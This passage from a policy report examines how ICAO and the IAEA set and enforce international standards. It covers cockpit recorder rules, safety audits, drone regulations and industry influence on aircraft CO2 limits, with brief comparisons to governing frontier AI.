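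The United States acted much later, although an incident in the country had shown why the change was useful. In July 2017, an Air Canada jet approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway. It descended to 100 feet and flew over two waiting aircraft before climbing away. By the time the airline understood how serious the incident was, the voice recorder had erased the audio of the approach. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, recommended 25-hour recorders in October 2018.

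The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, did not propose a rule requiring 25-hour cockpit voice recorders until December 2023. In May 2024, Congress passed a law that required them in airliners built from May 2025 and gave airlines until 2030 to refit older aircraft. The FAA's own rule, *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), followed on 2 February 2026, almost ten years after ICAO adopted the standard.

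Cost explains little of the delay. The FAA estimated that a 25-hour recorder would add at most $5,209 to the cost of each new aircraft, and that the rule's benefits would cover its costs if it prevented five deaths in 20 years. Pilots' unions objected because they feared that employers or prosecutors would use the longer recordings against crews, and that pilots would speak less freely as a result. The FAA replied that its rules already forbid it to use recordings to penalise pilots, but accepted that it does not control how airlines use them. Makers of smaller aircraft asked for more time, and the FAA gave them three years.

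This standard was not very stringent, since the technology existed and the EU already had a similar rule. It still took far longer to get through the American system than through ICAO.

### Filing a difference

Article 38 allows a state to depart from an international standard if it finds compliance impracticable or thinks a different rule necessary. The state must notify ICAO immediately, a step called filing a difference, and ICAO must tell the other members. When ICAO amends a standard, a state that does not change its own rules has 60 days from adoption to give notice or explain what it plans to do.

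The American recorder rule, for example, is stricter than ICAO's standard in one respect. ICAO's standard applies by weight, while the FAA's rule also covers lighter aircraft that must carry a recorder. The FAA therefore announced that it "intends to file a difference with ICAO". A long list of differences does not by itself show that a country is unsafe, because the country may have higher standards or a regulator that reports carefully.

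Differences matter more to passengers when a state's practice falls short of an ICAO standard than when it exceeds one. A state that reports no differences appears to comply, so a foreign pilot may assume that an airport or control tower follows the Annexes when it doesn't. States are also supposed to publish significant differences in their Aeronautical Information Publication, the national handbook that pilots and airlines use.

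Many states don't reliably notify ICAO of differences between their rules and its standards, or publish those differences. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, which covers 2022 to 2024, found that just over 60% of audited states had an effective system for identifying differences and notifying ICAO. About 80% had trouble identifying significant differences and publishing them in their handbooks. These figures describe national procedures and don't measure how many differences go unreported. But if almost 40% of audited states have no effective system for identifying and reporting differences, ICAO's list must be far from complete.

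The usual cause seems to be a shortage of qualified staff rather than concealment. An official has to understand the ICAO text, find the matching national rule and check what happens in practice. Some states have a procedure on paper but nobody qualified to carry it out. About a third also struggle to amend their aviation laws or regulations promptly, which creates new differences whenever ICAO changes an Annex.

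States cannot opt out of ICAO's rules of the air over the high seas, where no country has its own airspace. Article 12 of the Chicago Convention applies those rules there directly.

### Fourteen months from a fire to a new rule

ICAO can move faster when the danger is obvious and the remedy is simple. In January 2025 a fire destroyed an Air Busan aircraft, probably because a lithium-ion battery in an overhead compartment short-circuited. Fires from such batteries were already becoming more common in aircraft cabins. Power banks were especially worrying because their quality varies and they have less protection than batteries built into a device.

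ICAO's Dangerous Goods Panel analysed the problem with power banks at a meeting from 6 to 10 October 2025. ICAO's *New power bank restrictions will safeguard international aviation* notes that the Air Navigation Commission revised parts of the panel's proposal. The Council approved the new restrictions on 27 March 2026, according to ICAO's *Information Related to Addendum No. 1 to the 2025-2026 Edition*. Each person may now carry at most two power banks and may not recharge them on board. ICAO also recommends against using them to charge phones or other devices during the flight.

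The restrictions took effect on the day of the Council's decision, less than six months after the panel met. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Changes to rules on the carriage of lithium cells/batteries and power banks* gave the same starting date for Britain. ICAO could skip the usual wait because Article 90's disapproval period applies only to the Annexes, and ICAO made this change in its Technical Instructions for dangerous goods, a separate, detailed manual.

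South Korea and the Lufthansa Group restricted power banks before ICAO did, according to Lampert and Shepardson in *UN aviation agency limits use of power banks to two per passenger*. ICAO then set one minimum standard for everyone. It also helped that airlines could apply the new rule by telling passengers about it, without buying equipment or redesigning cabins.

### What a certificate is worth abroad

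Every aircraft on an international flight needs a certificate of airworthiness, and its crew need licences. The country where the aircraft is registered issues these documents or accepts ones issued elsewhere. Under Article 33, other member states must recognise them if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards.

Suppose an airline from Ghana wants to fly to Lisbon. If Ghana's requirements meet ICAO's minimum standards, Portugal has to accept the aircraft's certificate and the pilots' licences without examining everything again. Otherwise, Portugal doesn't have to accept them and the airline may lose the route, which gives it a strong reason to ask its own government for better regulation.

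Articles 39 and 40 apply the same idea to individual aircraft and crew members. If an aircraft failed part of an international airworthiness standard when it was certified, its certificate must list each failure. The aircraft may then fly internationally only with permission from the countries it enters. A pilot whose licence does not meet the international standard faces the same restriction.

The Convention also contains formal penalties. The Council can rule on disputes between states, and the Assembly must suspend the voting rights of a state that defaults on its obligations in such a dispute. Member states must close their airspace to an airline that defies a final ruling. These penalties apply only if a dispute reaches the Council, whereas Article 33 applies to every international flight.

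To apply Article 33, Portugal needs some way to know whether Ghana's requirements meet the standards and whether anyone enforces them.

### ICAO's audits

ICAO has audited national aviation authorities since 1999. Its auditors work through a list of questions about a state's laws, staff, inspections and accident investigations. The edition they used from 2022 to 2024 had 790 questions. If they cannot find enough evidence of compliance, they mark the answer "not satisfactory". The state's score is the percentage of applicable questions with satisfactory answers.

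The world average was 68.67% at the end of 2024, up from 62.47% ten years earlier. It reached 69% in 2025 according to Uniting Aviation's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*, or 69.8% according to Aviación al Día.

States do better at writing rules than at enforcing them:

| What the auditors examined | Average in 2014 | Average in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
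| Basic aviation law | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| Continuing inspections | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| Fixing known safety problems | 55.1% | 57.1% |

The score for fixing known problems rose by only two points in a decade, partly because regulators struggle to hire. About 45% of states do not ensure that their aviation or accident investigation authorities can attract and keep enough qualified technical staff, who can often earn more in industry. A similar share have not fully set up a programme to check that airlines continue to follow the rules after certification.

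Accident investigation scored lowest of the eight subject areas, at 56.1%. More than half of states lack the laws or agreements needed to protect investigation records such as cockpit voice recordings. The American pilots' fears that recordings will be misused are therefore realistic in much of the world. Longer recordings make this protection more important.

The headline score has some weaknesses. It counts every applicable question equally, so a missing procedure manual can lower it as much as a failure to inspect airlines. ICAO calculates a separate score for the questions that matter most to operational safety. Some results are also old. The audit programme carried out 20 activities in 2025 and postponed seven, according to ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026). ICAO has 193 member states, so that is roughly one activity per state every ten years, although it visits some states more often based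 on risk. The programme's new head, who previously ran safety audits for the airline association IATA, wants to explore time limits for results, but ICAO has not yet made a decision.

ICAO's audits are far more open than the IAEA's missions on nuclear security. *Safety Audit Results* lets anyone look up a country's scores and compare them with another country's or the world average. ICAO has audited 187 of its members at least once, so a government cannot easily avoid an audit by not inviting the auditors, although it can ask for a postponement.

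A poor score can prompt a state to fix problems quickly. Nigeria scored 70.12% in 2023 and 91.45% after a follow-up mission in April 2026, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria*. Such a mission examines evidence that the state has corrected earlier failings, so it is likely to find improvement. Full repeat audits have had more mixed results. Between 2014 and 2024, scores rose in 50 repeat audits, by almost 21 points on average, and fell in 39, by about 15. ICAO takes the overall gain as a sign that its audits work, but more than four in ten scores fell, so an audit doesn't guarantee lasting progress.

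### Pressure from the American and European markets

Regulators in large markets add their own checks. Under its International Aviation Safety Assessment programme, which began in 1992, the FAA assesses whether a foreign regulator meets ICAO's standards for licensing crews, operating aircraft and keeping them airworthy. If the regulator fails, its country's airlines can usually keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones, and American airlines cannot sell seats on those flights under their own flight numbers. Mexico had a failing rating from May 2021 to September 2023.

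The EU's list of banned airlines, first published in March 2006, can be harsher. It can exclude a single airline or every airline that a regulator oversees. The EU banned all Indonesian airlines in July 2007 and lifted the last of those bans in June 2018.

Under both programmes, technical failings lead to lost business, which a government notices sooner than a critical ICAO report. The programmes also let one country or bloc enforce standards that ICAO cannot enforce itself. Governments could similarly use access to their markets to support a standard for frontier AI.

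However, this pressure works best on countries whose airlines want to fly to the United States or Europe. It has hardly any effect on airlines that fly only domestically, and little on large markets. The United States could take ten years to meet the recorder standard because few countries would turn away American airliners for that reason. A smaller country that failed to meet several standards for that long would have much more to fear from the FAA.

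Mexico and Indonesia both regained access after their regulators satisfied the foreign authorities, which fits the idea that losing business pushes governments to improve oversight. These two cases cannot show how much the restrictions contributed, because both countries also had their own reasons to improve. Indonesia took eleven years to regain access, which suggests that a ban does not quickly give a weak regulator the trained inspectors it lacks.

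### Whether the system makes flying safer

ICAO has tried to show the effect of its audits on accidents. It applied the lowest fatal accident rate recorded between 1975 and 1999 to later traffic and compared the result with the actual number of fatal accidents. That number fell while traffic grew, so the projection ends up well above it.

The fall is real, but the comparison is weak evidence of what caused it. It assumes that, without the audits, flying would never have become safer than in its best year before 1999. Any later improvement in engines, cockpit warnings or pilot training therefore widens the gap between the two lines. ICAO credits better technology and other safety measures as well as the audits.

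A more convincing test would compare countries that came under pressure with similar countries that did not, and track both audit scores and accidents. Even then, the result would be hard to interpret because fatal accidents are so rare. A small country with a poor regulator can go years without one, and a single crash can make a good regulator look bad.

There is better evidence that the system changes what governments do than that it prevents accidents. Average audit scores rose in all eight subject areas over the decade, and the share of satisfactory answers on qualified staff rose by almost 15 percentage points. Having more trained inspectors plausibly prevents some accidents, but the scores measure how well a state can supervise aviation, not how safely its airlines fly.

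## ICAO's rules for drones and remotely piloted aircraft

ICAO usually needs about two years to write a standard. It began discussing pilotless aircraft in 2006, and in March 2026 its Council was due to consider delaying the main operating rules for them until November 2030. These rules cover remotely piloted aircraft, which a pilot on the ground flies by radio, on international flights among ordinary air traffic. ICAO leaves national governments to regulate the small drones that people fly over parks and building sites.

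### From the first meeting to a standard

Article 8 of the Chicago Convention, signed in 1944, forbids pilotless aircraft to fly over another country without that country's special permission. ICAO held an exploratory meeting in 2006 to discuss what else it should do. Participants at a second meeting, in 2007, saw no specific need yet for new standards and recommended practices (SARPs), and ICAO set up a study group instead.

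Some basic standards followed in 2012. According to training slides from ICAO (2025), a remotely piloted aircraft on an international flight needs permission from the country where it takes off and from every country it crosses. The operator must ask at least seven days ahead unless a country sets a different period. In 2012, ICAO planned to issue fuller standards between 2016 and 2018.

In 2014 a full expert panel took over from the study group. ICAO published a guidance manual the following year, well before most of the standards. States don't have to follow guidance, or file a difference if they ignore it, but the manual gave regulators a common starting point while the panel worked on the binding standards. The IAEA uses its Safety Reports on new reactors in much the same way.

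| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2006 | ICAO holds an exploratory meeting |
| 2007 | A second meeting sees no specific need for new standards yet; a study group begins work |
| 2012 | Basic rules on permission and registration marks apply; ICAO plans fuller standards for 2016 to 2018 |
| 2014 | ICAO creates a full panel |
| 2015 | ICAO publishes a guidance manual |
| 2021 | Airworthiness and radio link standards take effect, to apply from 2026 |
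| 2022 | Standards for remote pilots' licences apply |
| March 2024 | ICAO's Council adopts the operating standards |
| March 2026 | The panel approves its last sets of standards |
| 26 November 2026 | Original start date for the operating standards |
| November 2030 | Start date that the Air Navigation Commission recommended |

The operating standards form Part IV of Annex 6. ICAO's Council adopted them on 18 March 2024, according to the drone news site Unmanned Airspace. They took effect that July and were to apply from 26 November 2026, according to Uniting Aviation's *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems*.

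Part IV requires anyone who operates these aircraft internationally to hold an operator certificate, much as an airline does. When the Council adopted Part IV, earlier ICAO standards already covered the other two documents an international flight needs, a remote pilot's licence and a certificate of airworthiness. The pilot must be at least 18, complete an approved course and pass a medical examination. The airworthiness certificate covers the aircraft, the pilot's station on the ground and the radio link as a single system, because a fault in any of them could cause a crash.

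### The proposed delay to 2030

The Air Navigation Commission recommended that the operating standards apply from November 2030 instead, according to Diotalevi (2026), in *Report of the IFATCA Representative on the ICAO Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*. Diotalevi, who represents the air traffic controllers' federation on the panel, attributes the change to the amount of work and the time the Commission needs to review it. The panel had approved its remaining standards by 20 March 2026, but the Commission still had to process them.

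A proposed EU position of 6 March supported a postponement. The Council of the European Union's *EU coordination for the 237th session of the ICAO Council* (2026) states that the postponement is meant to align the operating standards with the remaining standards for these aircraft, and that the EU would have to extensively review and amend its own regulation on air operations. So even a large regulator that had supported ICAO's work for years was not ready to apply the resulting standards.

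ICAO's *Order of Business for the Fourth Meeting* (2026) lists the amendment on the Council's agenda for 27 March 2026. The agenda records no decision, and Diotalevi still described the new date as a proposal in a paper for a conference in late April. The Council probably agreed to a delay, since its technical commission had asked for one and European governments were preparing to support it. If the Council did not agree, the operating standards have applied since 26 November 2026.

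The airworthiness standards were due to apply from the same day. The EU's list of amendments for that session includes no delay for them, so their date probably didn't change. If so, a manufacturer could certify an aircraft under ICAO's standards up to four years before ICAO's rules for operating it apply.

The problem extends beyond drones. ICAO's *Order of Business for the Third and Fourth Meetings* (2026) also lists a Council discussion of "SARPs Applicability Dates Challenges" two days earlier. The proposed EU position was that start dates should be more realistic, based on stronger impact assessments and earlier warning of practical difficulties.

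### Radio links and collision avoidance

A remote pilot controls the aircraft through a command and control link, which ICAO calls the C2 link. The link takes time to carry a message, and it can fail. An operator may buy the link service from a communications company, which brings another firm into the safety system. ICAO's standards require the operator and the company to have a service agreement, which the operator's national regulator must approve.

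Delay matters because air traffic controllers keep aircraft a minimum distance apart. A cargo drone flying at 400 knots covers about 200 metres a second. If the link delays its response to a controller's instruction by three seconds, the drone flies about 600 metres further before turning. Controllers might then have to leave more space around it, which would reduce the number of aircraft they can handle near a busy airport.

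The panel had assumed that remotely piloted aircraft would make no difference to controllers. In March 2025 it began checking whether the existing distances leave enough room for the delay. It had not published final results by April 2026, but Diotalevi thought the aircraft might well need more space and said this would be "a major defeat for the entire Panel". He said his federation had warned of the problem repeatedly since 2018 and had sometimes been treated as a troublemaker. Controllers have an interest in avoiding extra work, but they would also have to manage the traffic if the assumption proved wrong.

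ICAO has agreed to publish initial figures for how well the radio link must perform in particular situations, especially over the high seas. Without them, two regulators could apply the same operating standards but accept links that perform very differently.

Remotely piloted aircraft also need a substitute for a pilot looking out of the window. A "detect and avoid" system uses sensors to find other aircraft and helps the drone keep clear of them. Its performance depends partly on the link to the remote pilot, since a late warning is less useful. The panel has finished the detect-and-avoid standards and manual, but guidance on how the system and the link work together is incomplete.

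Military interception shows how having no pilot on board can affect several sets of rules. A military jet intercepting an airliner relies heavily on visual signals that the airliner's crew can see and answer. A drone has no crew on board to do this, and its collision avoidance system might treat the jet as a hazard and turn the drone away. In June 2020 the panel agreed to set up a task force on the problem. Two other panels commented on the task force's proposals and asked for a safety assessment, so the task force devised an assessment method and consulted them again. The resulting amendments include a standard radio phrase to tell the intercepting crew that the drone has lost its link.

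### Fifteen panels and a few volunteers

Remotely piloted aircraft affect all 19 Annexes, so the panel could not write its standards alone. About 15 panels and other expert groups took part in consultation on the operating standards, which ran for eight rounds between July 2017 and September 2021, according to Unmanned Airspace's *ICAO RPAS panel approves Annex 6 Part IV*. The panel agreed its text in August 2022, and the Council adopted it 19 months later. That last stage took about as long as ICAO's whole process usually does.

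States and international organisations nominate the panel's members, whom ICAO describes as part of its voluntary workforce. The full panel meets twice a year for about a week, though smaller groups work in between. One group, which had to explain the radio link to national regulators, met 23 times in 14 weeks. Before a reorganisation in March 2026, the panel had 17 working groups and task forces, and Diotalevi sat on nine of them. Because the panel depends so much on a few people, it can't easily speed up by dividing the work further.

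After the controllers' federation submitted three papers asking for a review, the panel's chair eventually accepted that there were weaknesses in how the sets of standards fitted together and in how the panel managed the project. Diotalevi then led a "stress test", a tabletop exercise to find gaps and unclear provisions. Most of the problems it found were minor. But ICAO's staff had asked the testers to check only whether regulators could apply the rules, not whether the rules were safe, so the result provides little evidence about safety.

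The task was also demanding because the panel had to bring these aircraft into the same airspace and airports as airliners while maintaining the existing level of safety for aircraft with pilots on board. A rule that kept drones in their own airspace would have been far easier to write, but of little use to a company that wanted to fly cargo between ordinary airports.

By March 2026, ICAO had standards for pilots, airworthiness, operators and safety management. It was still finalising standards for air traffic management, detect and avoid, radio links and airports, according to Unmanned Airspace's *ICAO "agrees foundational principles of RPAS integration"*. The Council still had to adopt the panel's last drafts.

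### Who wrote the rules for small drones

ICAO's operating standards apply only to certified aircraft with licensed pilots on international flights under instrument flight rules, the rules airliners normally follow. For everything else, ICAO advises states to create categories and regulate each according to its risk. Its slides describe three:

- "Open" flights pose little risk. The drone weighs less than 25 kilograms, stays below 500 feet and remains within the pilot's sight. Taking holiday photographs is an example.
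- "Specific" flights pose more risk, perhaps because the drone is heavier or flies out of sight. They include deliveries and inspections of long pipelines.
- "Certified" flights resemble ordinary aviation, and ICAO's international standards apply to those that cross borders under instrument flight rules.

In 2019, the EU adopted a regulation based on these categories. Its annex, *UAS Operations in the Open and Specific Categories* (2020), contains the sort of detail that ICAO left to states. For example, the pilot of one class of light drone must take an online course and score at least 75% in an online exam. If the drone is set to follow its pilot automatically, it must stay within 50 metres of them.

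The specific category is harder to regulate, because the same delivery drone poses different dangers over farmland than over a city centre. Much of the method for handling these differences came from the Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of national aviation regulators. JARUS is separate from ICAO and develops common technical recommendations, but it can't require its members to adopt them.

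Under JARUS's method, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), the operator first scores the danger to people on the ground, based on the drone's size and speed and how many people live or gather below. Measures such as a parachute can lower this score. The operator then assesses the chance of meeting another aircraft. Together, the two results place the flight on a six-level scale. At higher levels, the operator must meet stricter requirements for the drone's design, crew training and maintenance, and provide stronger evidence that it meets them.

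The method therefore sets requirements for a particular flight rather than for a type of drone. A regulator can use it for a new design without waiting for a standard specific to that design. Its weakness is that the operator supplies much of the evidence, so the regulator needs staff who can tell when an assessment is too optimistic.

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, has added version 2.5 of SORA to its drone rules, according to Unmanned Airspace's *ESA publishes new revision of its Easy Access Rules*. It made the change in a decision of 15 September 2025, which EASA's *Corrigendum to Decision 2025/018/R of the Executive Director of the Agency* (2025) describes as amending guidance and "acceptable means of compliance". Operators can use these means to show that they comply with the regulation, or propose others. EASA could therefore adopt the new version without asking EU legislators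 to change the law.

Countries with small aviation authorities could not easily produce all this themselves, so ICAO offers an online toolkit and model regulations that governments can copy or adapt. Part 101 of the model covers low-risk flights, and Part 102 covers flights that need more scrutiny. The model regulations are templates, not SARPs, so a country can change them without notifying ICAO.

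Regional cooperation has also helped. In July 2025, regulators in Asia and the Pacific adopted shared reference materials on drones and air taxis. *Asia Pacific Region Adopts Reference Materials for the Regulation of Air Taxis* (2025), an announcement by Singapore's civil aviation authority (CAAS), lists small states such as Nauru and Tuvalu among those involved, as well as manufacturers such as EHang and Archer Aviation.

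### Whether ICAO was too slow

ICAO adopted the operating standards six years after its planned period ended, and a start in November 2030 would come 24 years after the first meeting. Even after that date, an operator who wants to cross several countries will need permission from each one, because the operating standards keep that older requirement. According to ATC News' *ICAO prepares international legal framework for transformative changes in civil aviation* (2026), ICAO's Legal Committee confirmed in late October 2026 that more work was needed on how the Chicago Convention applies to aircraft without a pilot on board, partly to avoid fragmented national rules.

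For small drones, however, ICAO had good reason to leave the rules to states. A drone that inspects a roof in Lyon doesn't land in another country, so no foreign regulator has to trust its certificate. Cheap camera drones also became common only after the 2007 meeting, so a detailed standard from that year would probably have fitted them badly. National regulators could try different rules, and JARUS could revise its method as they learned more. This division of labour would be harder to apply to AI models, because a company can offer the same model in most countries on the same day.

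The argument that ICAO chose to wait is much weaker for large aircraft. The IAEA's plan makes a new Safety Guide wait until the technology has matured, whereas ICAO planned to finish its standards by 2018 but missed that date. The reasons given for the latest delay are unfinished companion standards and the time needed for review, not a wish to collect more evidence from flights.

Postponing the operating standards in 2026 still made sense. If they applied before ICAO had settled how well a radio link must perform, each country would have to set its own requirement, and a poor choice could endanger airline passengers. ICAO's Council made the more avoidable mistake in 2024, when it set a date less than three years away for standards that depended on others still in draft. Operators and regulators who prepared for that date may now have to wait four more years, while those who did nothing lose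 very little.

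## Industry influence on aircraft emission rules and nuclear standards

Aircraft makers, airlines and nuclear operators have no vote at ICAO or the IAEA, but they can influence a standard by supplying the information that governments rely on, or through people who work for both industry and government. ICAO's limit on carbon dioxide (CO2) from aircraft is a useful test of how much this influence matters, because outside analysts have measured how demanding the limit is. The limit protects the climate rather than passengers, but ICAO's Council adopts it the same way as a safety standard.

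### The environment committee and its observers

The Committee on Aviation Environmental Protection (CAEP) has prepared ICAO's noise and emission standards since 1983. In September 2025 it had 34 member states and 20 observers, according to ICAO, and more than 1,200 experts took part in its work. Nine of the observers are non-governmental organisations. Seven represent industries: airlines, aircraft manufacturers, airports, air navigation services, business aviation, oil and biofuels. One represents pilots, and the International Coalition for Sustainable Aviation represents environmental groups.

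CAEP's terms of reference require it to consider technical feasibility, economic reasonableness and environmental benefit. Manufacturers' costs are therefore a legitimate part of the discussion, and manufacturers know the most about them. CANSO (2020), the association for air navigation services, tells its members that seats on ICAO's panels let them represent the industry's views. CANSO also says it gives ICAO specialist knowledge, and the same person may represent the industry and provide that knowledge in one meeting.

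### The options in 2016

ICAO scores each type of aircraft on the fuel it burns while cruising, adjusted for the size of its cabin:

metric value = (average of 1/SAR) ÷ RGF^0.24

SAR is the distance the aircraft flies on a unit of fuel, and RGF is roughly its floor area. An aircraft with twice the floor area of another can burn about 18% more fuel per kilometre and get the same score, because 2^0.24 is about 1.18. The score must stay below a limit that depends on the aircraft's maximum take-off mass.

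In February 2016 CAEP had ten possible limits to choose from, with 10 the strictest. There were to be separate limits for new designs and for designs already in production. The campaign group Transport & Environment's *ICAO decides CO2 standard* listed what the main participants wanted for aircraft over 60 tonnes, which produce more than 90% of aviation's emissions:

| Participant | New designs | Existing designs |
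|---|---|---|
| Environmental groups | 10 | 10 |
| United States | 9 | 8 to 9 |
| European Union | 7 or higher | 6 or higher |
| Manufacturers | 6 | 2 |

Aircraft first met option 2 in the early 1980s. CAEP chose a level halfway between options 8 and 9 for large new designs, and a limit about 4% looser for existing ones. Both were much stricter than the manufacturers had proposed. If industry had controlled the decision, the limits would presumably have been closer to its proposals.

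But the range of options was narrow. CAEP had agreed to consider only technology that was already flying in 2016, so even option 10 required no new technology. Yet the limit for new designs would mostly affect aircraft entering service after 2024.

### How many aircraft already met the limit

ICAO's Council adopted the standard in March 2017, according to GreenAir News. It has applied to new designs since 2020 and will apply to every newly built airliner from 2028.

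Hameed and Rutherford (2025), in *Fuel burn of new commercial jet aircraft*, compared this standard with the aircraft manufacturers delivered. They work for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation that favours stricter limits. In 2016, the year CAEP agreed the standard, the average new aircraft was already 6% better than the 2028 limit. By 2024 it was 8% better, and only about 5% of the passenger aircraft delivered that year failed to meet the limit. The Airbus A350-900 was 17% better than the limit.

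The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reached a similar conclusion when it adopted matching limits. It expected no new emission cuts, because aircraft that failed the limits would probably be out of production or seek an exemption by 2028, E&E News reported. The EPA argued that the rule would prevent manufacturers from returning to higher emissions.

Some people considered the standard more ambitious. The American environmental group EDF, in *UN agency’s new efficiency standard takes first step on aircraft carbon emissions*, praised the limit for large new designs but found the one for existing designs weaker. A Boeing manager said in Flightglobal's *Airline industry set to show it is serious about CO2* that the limits were stricter than the company had expected a few years earlier, and that Boeing had kept them in mind when designing the 737 MAX and 777X. The prospect of a standard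 may therefore have improved some aircraft before it took effect, although Boeing also had a reason to make them efficient because airlines want to save fuel.

No manufacturer had certified an aircraft under the limit for new designs by early 2025. Hameed and Rutherford count only four new types in service since 2020, all variants of earlier designs. A manufacturer can avoid this limit for years by updating an old design. In an earlier analysis, the ICCT calculated that a standard for new designs alone would cover only about 5% of the world's fleet in 2030.

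### Manufacturers' data in the 2025 revision

CAEP agreed to tighten the standard in February 2025. ICAO's *Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2026) describes the analysis behind the decision. The analysis covered 156 aircraft, 137 of which needed a CO2 value. Manufacturers supplied 115 of these values (84%). Another 20 came from a commercial computer model, which CAEP used with the manufacturers' approval, and two came from official certification records.

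Manufacturers also supplied every "technology response", an estimate of how far a company could improve an aircraft to meet a stricter limit. These estimates affected which limits looked worthwhile. CAEP examined seven options for new designs, from A (3% tighter for large aircraft) to G (17% tighter). At option D, no aircraft in the smaller wide-body class could comply, even with the improvements manufacturers had offered. One of CAEP's two models then replaced those aircraft with larger ones, which make fewer flights, so emissions fell sharply. The other model left the class unchanged, and option D appeared to save less CO2 than some looser options. A company that understated how far it could improve its aircraft might therefore make a strict limit look pointless in the second model.

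There is no evidence that any company did so, but the manufacturers' answers depended on which levels CAEP asked about. After some committee members wanted to know about levels between the main options, CAEP went back to the manufacturers about 47 aircraft. They offered further improvements for 16, some to noise rather than emissions. The first answers were not necessarily misleading, since an aircraft that can improve by 6% would pass a test at 5% but fail one at 7%. CAEP did not rerun its models with the new answers.

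CAEP eventually chose a limit 10% tighter for large new designs, between options D and E, and 3% tighter for small ones. *Emissions Technical* (Owen, 2025) reports that 38% of the aircraft already met option D. The new limit applies to designs submitted for certification from the end of 2031. According to ICAO's *New aircraft will face stricter environmental standards*, the Council adopted it on 27 March 2026, and the amendment took effect on 3 August.

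CAEP was much more lenient on existing designs. From 2035, a newly built aircraft of 70 to 115 tonnes, such as an Airbus A320neo or Boeing 737 MAX, will have to meet the limit that CAEP set for new designs in 2016. That limit was the loosest option CAEP analysed for aircraft of that size. It is about 4% tighter than the 2028 limit, which the average new aircraft already beat by 8% in 2024. For aircraft above 150 tonnes, the 2035 limit is another 2% tighter. CAEP also assumed that only technology proven by 2029 would be available, six years before the limit applies.

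Owen, who helps lead CAEP's emissions group, explains that the limit for existing designs is meant to prevent backsliding and remove poor performers, while the limit for new designs can influence future aircraft. Hameed and Rutherford put more weight on the limit for existing designs, because if the limit for new designs is too strict, a manufacturer can abandon a new aircraft and keep selling the old one. They wanted all newly built aircraft to meet a limit 15% below the 2028 level, starting in 2032. Their argument looks stronger for the next decade, since neither Boeing nor Airbus plans a new narrow-body design before the mid-2030s.

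Cost doesn't obviously explain CAEP's choice either. In its own model, tighter limits on existing designs reduced both total costs and emissions. But the model took aircraft that failed the limits out of production and replaced them with others, so a manufacturer could lose sales even as total costs fell.

### Industry staff and closed meetings

*Industry Influence on Aviation Hits Cruising Altitude* (2025), by InfluenceMap, a think tank that tracks corporate lobbying on climate, examined who attended the February 2025 meeting. Corporate representatives made up 34% of the delegates and outnumbered environmental delegates by 14 to one, up from ten to one in 2022 and seven to one in 2019. Eight people on state delegations worked for aviation or fossil fuel companies at the time. An earlier InfluenceMap study found more than 20 such people at ICAO's climate meetings, according to Eco-Business'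 *Global sustainable jet travel talks too opaque, exposed to corporate tinkering*.

The eight state delegates are more troubling than the ratio, because a company employee on a state delegation may help decide how that state votes, while industry observers cannot vote. The ratio could also change a lot with a few absences, since environmental groups have only one observer organisation in CAEP. ICAO does not publish delegates' employers, so InfluenceMap relied partly on LinkedIn, as Corporate Europe Observatory did for the European AI committee. The search could miss people, and it does not show whether the eight influenced their governments' positions.

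The Committee on Aviation Environmental Protection (CAEP), part of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), closes its meetings to the media and does not publish the papers that states and companies submit. Delegates have to sign non-disclosure agreements. CAEP's report on its February 2025 meeting came out in September, 11 days before ICAO's Assembly, with the names of contributors removed. These rules are hard to reconcile with ICAO's description of its standard-setting process as "transparent", although its impact assessment does set out the options and assumptions in detail.

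The positions in the 2016 table became public only because the European Parliament posted a briefing on its website. ICAO had refused to admit the Parliament's delegation, on the grounds that CAEP's meeting was technical, not political. Outsiders have no similar list for 2025, so they cannot tell whether the mild limit on existing designs was what the manufacturers asked for or a compromise they disliked. Transport & Environment accepts that companies' data need protection but sees no need to keep the whole discussion secret.

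InfluenceMap's *Corporate Capture and the UN International Civil Aviation Organization* (2025) concludes that there is a strong case of "policy capture", which the OECD defines as decisions that mainly reflect the interests of a narrow group. The evidence on the CO2 standard supports a weaker claim. Governments went well beyond the manufacturers' proposals in 2016, but existing technology had already limited their options.

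### Observer comments on nuclear standards

The IAEA keeps a better record of what industry asks for. In 2022, seven countries and one industry association commented on the proposal for DS537, the guide to innovative reactor technology. The association, ENISS, represents European nuclear operators. Germany made 20 of the 47 comments, the British nuclear regulator and the United Arab Emirates made eight each, and ENISS made two.

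In its first comment, ENISS asked how the guide would differ from another planned guide on safety assessment, and what "safety demonstration" meant, since the IAEA's glossary had no entry for it. The IAEA added an explanation and promised to clarify the term. The second comment corrected a wrong paragraph number, and the IAEA accepted the correction. Neither request would have made the guide more lenient.

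The British regulator, ONR, got at least part of what it wanted on seven of its eight comments. It warned, for example, that the guide could become too long, or so general that it added nothing. The IAEA declined to rule out advice on new ways of demonstrating safety, such as AI. Across all 47 comments, the IAEA clearly rejected only four requests, two German, one Belgian and one British.

The IAEA refused so few requests that the acceptance rate is weak evidence of whether it favours industry. The comments also concerned a proposal of a few pages, and operators have more money at stake once a draft recommends particular tests or safety margins. States may then submit some of the operators' objections as their own comments, which take precedence over observers' comments. The published comments don't show which national requests began with a company.

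### The IAEA's duty to promote nuclear energy

Critics have long argued that the IAEA has a conflict of interest. Its Statute directs it to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity" (Article II) and also makes it responsible for setting safety standards (Article III). An agency charged with promoting nuclear power may hesitate to write rules that make reactors more expensive, even without pressure from industry.

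Governments have taken industry influence on their domestic regulators seriously. In 1974 the US Congress split up its Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires its parties to separate their regulators from bodies that promote nuclear energy. Japan made this separation only after the Fukushima accident.

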